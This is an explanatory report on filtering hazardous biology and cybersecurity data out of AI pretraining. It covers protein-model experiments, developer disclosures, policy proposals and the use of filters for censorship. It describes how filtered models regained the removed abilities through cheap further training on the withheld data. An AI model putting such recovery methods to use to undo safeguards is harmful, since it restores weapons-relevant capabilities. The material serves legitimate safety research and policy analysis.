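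According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering as a justification for releasing weights openly. To test how durable filtering is in such models, the Institute's researchers, with colleagues from the University of Oxford and other organizations, trained a set of models from scratch. They used an existing design called ESM-2 at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some models were trained on all the data, and others on filtered data. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, while the broadest removed all viral proteins and any protein closely resembling one.

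The filters made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but changed the loss on other proteins by no more than 0.008. They were also more effective in larger models, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* had found for text. When the researchers scaled up from the smallest model to the largest, a filtered model's predictions of the effects of mutations improved only 36 percent as much as an unfiltered model's on viral proteins, but 99 percent as much on other proteins.

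At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but raised the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. A filter can also only remove knowledge that the model would otherwise have learned. In the largest model, about three-quarters of the lost performance at predicting viral sequences came from one family of viruses, which the models trained on unfiltered data predicted best.

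The researchers then trained the filtered models on the withheld data. Overall performance on viral proteins returned to the unfiltered level in both tasks they checked, though scores on a few individual tests stayed slightly lower. The most expensive recovery, in the largest model, cost $47 to $79 in computing. The added training also made the 650-million-parameter model slightly worse at other proteins, but this loss was much smaller than its gain on viral ones. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* concludes that filtering is moderately effective and "not durable".

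This result seems to be the opposite of O'Brien and colleagues', partly because the two teams judged similar amounts of computation by different standards. At the 8.32 operations per parameter and token used earlier to estimate training computation, O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million tokens come to about 17 × 10¹⁸ operations. The largest protein model recovered after 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸. O'Brien and colleagues called the safeguard durable because defeating unlearning takes much less computation, while the protein-model team called it cheap to reverse based on what renting the chips would cost.

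### Why proteins may be a poor guide to papers

The biggest difference is how easily the data can be found. Most relevant protein sequences are in public databases, so the Institute's researchers didn't count the cost of finding them. They say this is reasonable for proteins but may not be for other kinds of data. A database entry also records which organism a protein comes from. Scientific papers have no comparable label to show which of several million contains a hazardous detail, so finding it takes expert work, and O'Brien and colleagues base their argument on the need for that work.

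Good labels also make filtering easier, so the protein filters probably start out letting through much less than a text filter does. A finding that a text filter removes from one collection of papers may still appear in a review or a lecture.

Protein models and language models also learn different things. Predicting a protein sequence depends on patterns shared by many related sequences, so a model can improve on all of them at once. In the Institute's study, further training on permitted data alone restored part of the lost skill at predicting mutations, whereas training on Wikipedia articles restored none of the removed knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' language models. A research finding is more like an isolated fact. Chang and colleagues found that a model tends to forget such a fact unless it appears again in training, so restoring thousands of them may take more training than restoring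 a general skill. This is a reason to expect the effects of filtering to last longer in language models, but nobody has compared the two directly.

The protein models in the study take only a single sequence as input, so a user couldn't supply the missing material alongside the question. The researchers note that some other protein models retrieve related sequences, and that filtering may protect those less well.

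It is also uncertain how much harder removed knowledge is to recover in larger models. The computing needed for recovery rose with every increase in model size, and the researchers think it could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. It rose roughly three- to sixfold from 650 million to 3 billion parameters, but the larger model needs about four times as much computing per token anyway, so that increase may only reflect the general demands of training a larger model. The study also had just one training run for each model and used a single model design, which does relatively badly on viral proteins even before any data is removed.

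## What developers disclose, and proposals to control the data earlier

O'Brien and colleagues reported how many documents their filters removed and how models trained with and without filtering did on the same exams. The companies behind the most widely used models have published much less. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety. But even a true report that a company filtered its data is weak evidence that its model lacks hazardous knowledge, because the filter may have removed very little, or removed a great deal without reducing that knowledge.

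### OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company filtered the pretraining data, which focused on science, technology and code, for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused the CBRN filters from GPT-4o, an older closed model. The passage gives no figure for how much text the filters removed or how much they lowered any score.

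OpenAI gives more detail about what the finished model could do. Its researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, as an attacker might. They concluded that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high capability in biology and chemistry, and that at least one existing open model came close to its performance on most tests. These results don't show whether the filters helped, because the model might have fallen short without them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues that found one implementation of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, and suggests that success may depend on how a developer implements the filter. The card's short description of the data doesn't explain how OpenAI implemented its own.

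OpenAI also trained the models to search the web and open pages, so a user who gave them a browsing tool could have them fetch a published paper that the filters had removed from the training data.

Two days later, OpenAI published its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which mentions "rigorous filtering" of the training data for quality and risk, and steps to reduce personal information. OpenAI also used moderation software and safety classifiers to keep out harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors. The passage doesn't mention biology or chemistry. Yet OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as highly capable in both fields, as a precaution, while it treated gpt-oss as below that level. It therefore gave a vaguer description of filtering for the model it was more worried about. Outsiders can't tell from that description whether OpenAI used the same CBRN filters without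 mentioning them or relied on the safeguards it can run around a closed model.

### Other companies, and one measured effect

Google DeepMind and Meta have published little about their filtering methods. Anthropic published the experiment by Chen and colleagues, which measured a filter's effect on models trained for the study, not on any version of Claude.

*Beam Model Technical Report* describes the safety work on Reflection's open-weight model as a combination of filtering for harmful content and post-training, but its detailed description of the filtering lists duplicate passages, sexual content and personal data. Reflection says future filtering will include "tailored proactive detection for individual harms", so it apparently did not filter Beam's pretraining data for hazardous biology or chemistry, although nearly a quarter of that text was STEM material.

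Beam's protection therefore comes mostly from post-training. In Reflection's tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests and answered 81.5 percent of harmless ones. These figures are respectable for the model as released, but they measure how often it complies with requests, which further training can change, and are weak evidence of the knowledge it contains.

The most informative recent disclosure is about cyberattacks and comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. On October 24, 2026, it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights by November 4. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training corpus and the reinforcement-learning exercises, while keeping general coding skills. The company then tested the model on finding and exploiting software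 vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures.

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model couldn't solve, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but reduced the number it could solve by only about a tenth. The drop in successes matters more for safety, since an attacker needs the model to succeed and can try again when it fails. The filtered model also still beat its predecessor, Kimi K3.

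The removal may have had such a modest effect because it came late. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a newsletter article about the launch, writes that Moonshot traced the hacking ability to security material in its general midtraining data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, and cut both. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in the main stage of pretraining. Rathi and Radford's medical filter lost most of its effect when it started partway through training, and Moonshot started removing security material even later than that.

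Cybersecurity is also hard to filter. Finding a flaw in order to repair it is much of the work of exploiting it, so a developer can't cleanly remove a model's ability to attack software while keeping its ability to defend it. *Open Technical Problems* leaves open whether filtering can limit abilities this closely intertwined, and suggests that filtering works better on whole fields of science.

The table compares what each company wrote about its filter with what the two research teams reported. The last column gives scores without and with filtering.

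| Developer or study | Target of the filter | Amount removed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | CBRN, mainly biosecurity | no figure | none given |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | harmful or sensitive content | no figure | none given |
| Reflection, Beam | duplicates, personal data, sexual content | no figure | none given |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | cybersecurity | no figure | 90.5% → 81.0% |
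| Chen and colleagues | CBRN weapons | no figure | 33.7% → 30.8% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak filter | proxy biology | 8.4% of web documents | 43.0% → 34.0% |

Only O'Brien and colleagues gave information for every column in the table. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes how developers of biological models have at least tended to name the data they exclude from training.

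All three companies that released open weights also defended doing so by comparing their models with others. OpenAI checked whether existing open models already came close to gpt-oss. Reflection asked whether Beam added risk beyond what comparable open models had already introduced. Moonshot, according to Maier, argued that K3.1 Pro trailed closed models that had been public for at least three months. This argument has some merit, because withholding a model does little good if people can already download an equally capable one. But a model can pass such a test with a weak filter or none, and every model that passes raises the baseline for the next one.

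### How much a company can safely publish

*Open Technical Problems*, which O'Brien helped to write, criticizes the lack of these figures. Without them, failures are as hard to interpret as successes. If filtering did little for gpt-oss, that could mean that the method fails in capable models, or that OpenAI's filter missed most of the relevant text. A few numbers would help to distinguish these explanations, which have very different implications for anyone deciding whether to build a filter.

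Companies have a good reason to withhold some information, since a list of removed papers would be what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. O'Brien and colleagues withheld the documents they removed, and a company could reasonably keep its keyword list and trained classifier private too. Publishing a list of removed papers would also be somewhat unfair to scientists, because these filters make many mistakes. For example, the researchers who compared the blood of hepatitis patients with that of healthy people would probably not want their paper listed as hazardous.

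That argument applies to the documents and the tools for finding them. It doesn't apply to the percentage of the corpus that a filter removed, the general subject it targeted or the computing power it used, since none of these identifies a particular paper. Nor does it apply to scores before and after filtering, unless they are broken down by topic finely enough to show where the filter is weakest. Moonshot published such before-and-after scores without revealing any of the text it had removed.

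A before-and-after comparison is expensive, though. Moonshot filtered late in training, so it presumably had to repeat only the last stages. A company that filters the main corpus would have to pretrain the whole model twice, and few would spend that much for a comparison. Such a company could instead train pairs of small models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the corpus, as Roland and colleagues did, and publish the trend. This would leave some doubt about the full-sized model, but it would be far better than publishing no figure.

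People who build on open models also have a use for these figures. A hospital choosing a model would want to know whether the developer had removed a large share of the virology papers, because the gap may not show until a doctor asks about an unusual infection. Rathi and Radford's filtered models gave fluent, false answers to health questions, and a user who doesn't know that a subject is missing from the training data has little reason to distrust such answers.

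### What official and expert guidance asks

In May 2026, researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. To reduce biological and chemical risks, they called for shared filters that keep weapons-relevant content out of training data. They also described careful selection of training data as the safeguard currently hardest to remove from an open model after release, but acknowledged that nobody yet knows which kinds of ability it works for. Tse and colleagues count the resulting Singapore Consensus among several major scientific reports that urge developers to address the risks of dual-use capabilities while keeping the benefits of openness.

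Sharing a filter would save computation, because most of it goes into preparing the classifier, which a second developer can reuse. Vetted companies could also share the filter without publishing it, which would ease the conflict between secrecy and cooperation. But every developer using it would inherit the same mistakes. If the classifier missed a hazardous subject, every model would be trained on it, and if it wrongly removed a branch of medicine, a doctor couldn't get around the gap by switching to a competitor's model.

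The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is also non-binding and measured in its claims. It calls filtering effective against "some undesired capabilities" and promising for making open models harder to tamper with, but notes that whether a text is harmful depends on context.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open-weight models keep a wider margin of safety than closed models need, because closed models have other safeguards that reduce the risk. They want these developers to respond earlier to signs of dangerous ability. For filtering, this suggests that a score like Kimi's 81 percent should worry the developer of an open model more than the developer of a closed one. They also cite a recommendation from TC260, a Chinese standards body, that developers of open models work with the open-source community to clarify responsibilities for disclosing risks and to clearly define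 prohibited uses.

Most rules with legal force address hazardous training data only indirectly. China's draft export controls of October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities, AsiaOne reports. Such a rule applies to what a system can do and lets the developer decide how to comply, by filtering or otherwise. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary can reveal that a company used a large collection of scientific papers, but it is much less useful for judging a safety filter, because that requires knowing what the company removed from the collection and whether the removal reduced the model's knowledge.

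### Restricting data before it enters a corpus

Developers filter text that is already public, and each one has to find the same hazardous papers again. Some biosecurity researchers would prefer to control access when the data first appears. They propose grading new data on pathogens by how much it could help someone cause harm. Most of it would stay open, and scientists would apply for access to the riskiest part. Web crawlers would never collect that part, so even a developer with no filter would train without it.

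The appeal of restricting data at the source is clearest for biological models. The AI Security Institute's researchers could cheaply restore the abilities of filtered protein models only because the withheld sequences were in public databases. If those sequences had been available only on application, cheap computing wouldn't have been enough. For language models, O'Brien and colleagues rely on a shortage of good data for protection, and restricting data at the source would increase that shortage.

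The proposal can do little about material that is already public, because nobody can take back a dataset once others have copied it. Decades of papers would stay in the archives, along with the reviews and lectures that restate them. The benefit would therefore grow slowly, as newer research made the older data less important.

Restricting access also suits databases better than prose. Protein models learn from sequences, which a database can put behind a login, but language models learn from the articles that describe the work. A restriction meant to affect language models would therefore have to withhold methods or results from the articles themselves. The US advisory board recommended something close to this for the bird flu papers in December 2011, but later reversed its position.

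The objections from open science were already part of that dispute, in which the majority wanted to protect disease surveillance and international cooperation. Outbreaks often begin far from the institutions that would run an application process, and a small laboratory in an affected country can't easily wait for a committee to approve its request. Restricted data is also harder for other scientists to check, so errors in it may last longer. Someone also has to assign the grades, and even the board's specialists disagreed on that kind of judgment.

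The strength of these objections depends on how narrow the top grade is. If it covered only a few datasets a year, most virologists would never notice, and a fast route for public health laboratories might prevent much of the remaining harm. If it expanded to whole families of viruses, it would restrict too much, as the text filters do, but with worse consequences, because a wrongly restricted paper is lost to scientists as well as to models.

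### The same filters in a censor's hands

Software that filters virology out of a model's training data could also filter out the history of a massacre. *Position* argues that AI alignment methods, which aim to make models behave as people intend, serve whoever controls them. A government can require companies to use these methods against dissent, and a company's owner can use them to promote a private agenda.

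*Position* compares filtering with other ways to control a model. Filtering requires access to the pretraining pipeline, a great deal of computing and considerable expertise. Adding a hidden instruction to a finished chatbot takes almost no resources and little skill, but its effect is superficial, whereas filtering changes what the model knows. *Position* cites a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies begin by removing "problematic" information and building a set of forbidden keywords. O'Brien and colleagues later used much the same method for biology. The Chinese Communist Party's newspaper has also built a corpus of approved text for training.

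A government can shape models it doesn't control, without any developer having to filter the data. *Position* cites findings that Western models give censored answers when users write in simplified Chinese, and attributes this to training text that reflects years of government control of publishing.

These examples weaken the charge against safety researchers somewhat. The Chinese companies were filtering by keyword before O'Brien and colleagues published their study, and a state that already controls its newspapers and internet would learn little about censorship from a paper on biology. *Position* itself also ranks filtering as the most laborious of the three methods it compares. A government with power over a company can order it to train the model to refuse, and can later revise the list of forbidden topics without paying for a new pretraining run. Filters are also better suited to obscure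 facts than to famous events, which appear in so many documents and languages that a filter would have to catch nearly all of them.

This reply is weaker for open-weight models. A user can train away a model's refusals to discuss a banned subject, but that won't teach it history left out of its training data. The user would have to supply articles about it, and people living under censorship are the least likely to have them. Filtering is useful against weapons because it is hard to undo, and that would make it just as useful to a government that wanted an event forgotten.

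*Position* considers alignment research necessary to prevent serious harm and doesn't call for an end to it. It uses "misuse" only for control that violates human rights, including access to information, or that serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users. Removing a narrow set of laboratory details to prevent an attack would not clearly do either. The paper recommends competition among many different models, better auditing and public education. A single shared filter like the one proposed in Singapore would fit poorly with the recommendation for competition.

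Auditing matters most where filters are secret. If a company withholds its list of removed documents to avoid guiding attackers, outsiders cannot check that the list contains only hazardous science. Publishing the filter's target and the share of text it removed would help a little. If a supposedly narrow biology filter removed a tenth of all news articles, for example, that would suggest the filter was too broad. An independent auditor could also read a random sample of the removed documents in confidence and report how many matched the stated purpose, without publishing their titles.
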